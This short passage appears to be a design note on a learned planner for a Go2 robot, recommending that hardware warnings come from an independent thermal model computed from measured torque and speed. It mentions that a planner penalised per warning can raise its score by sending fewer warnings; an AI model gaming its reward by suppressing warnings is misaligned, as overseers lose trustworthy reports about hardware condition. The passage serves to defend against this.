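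Warnings about the hardware should also come from software outside the learned policy. A planner that loses points for every warning can raise its score by sending fewer. A thermal model like the one for the Go2 can calculate the expected temperature from measured torque and speed, without relying on the planner.
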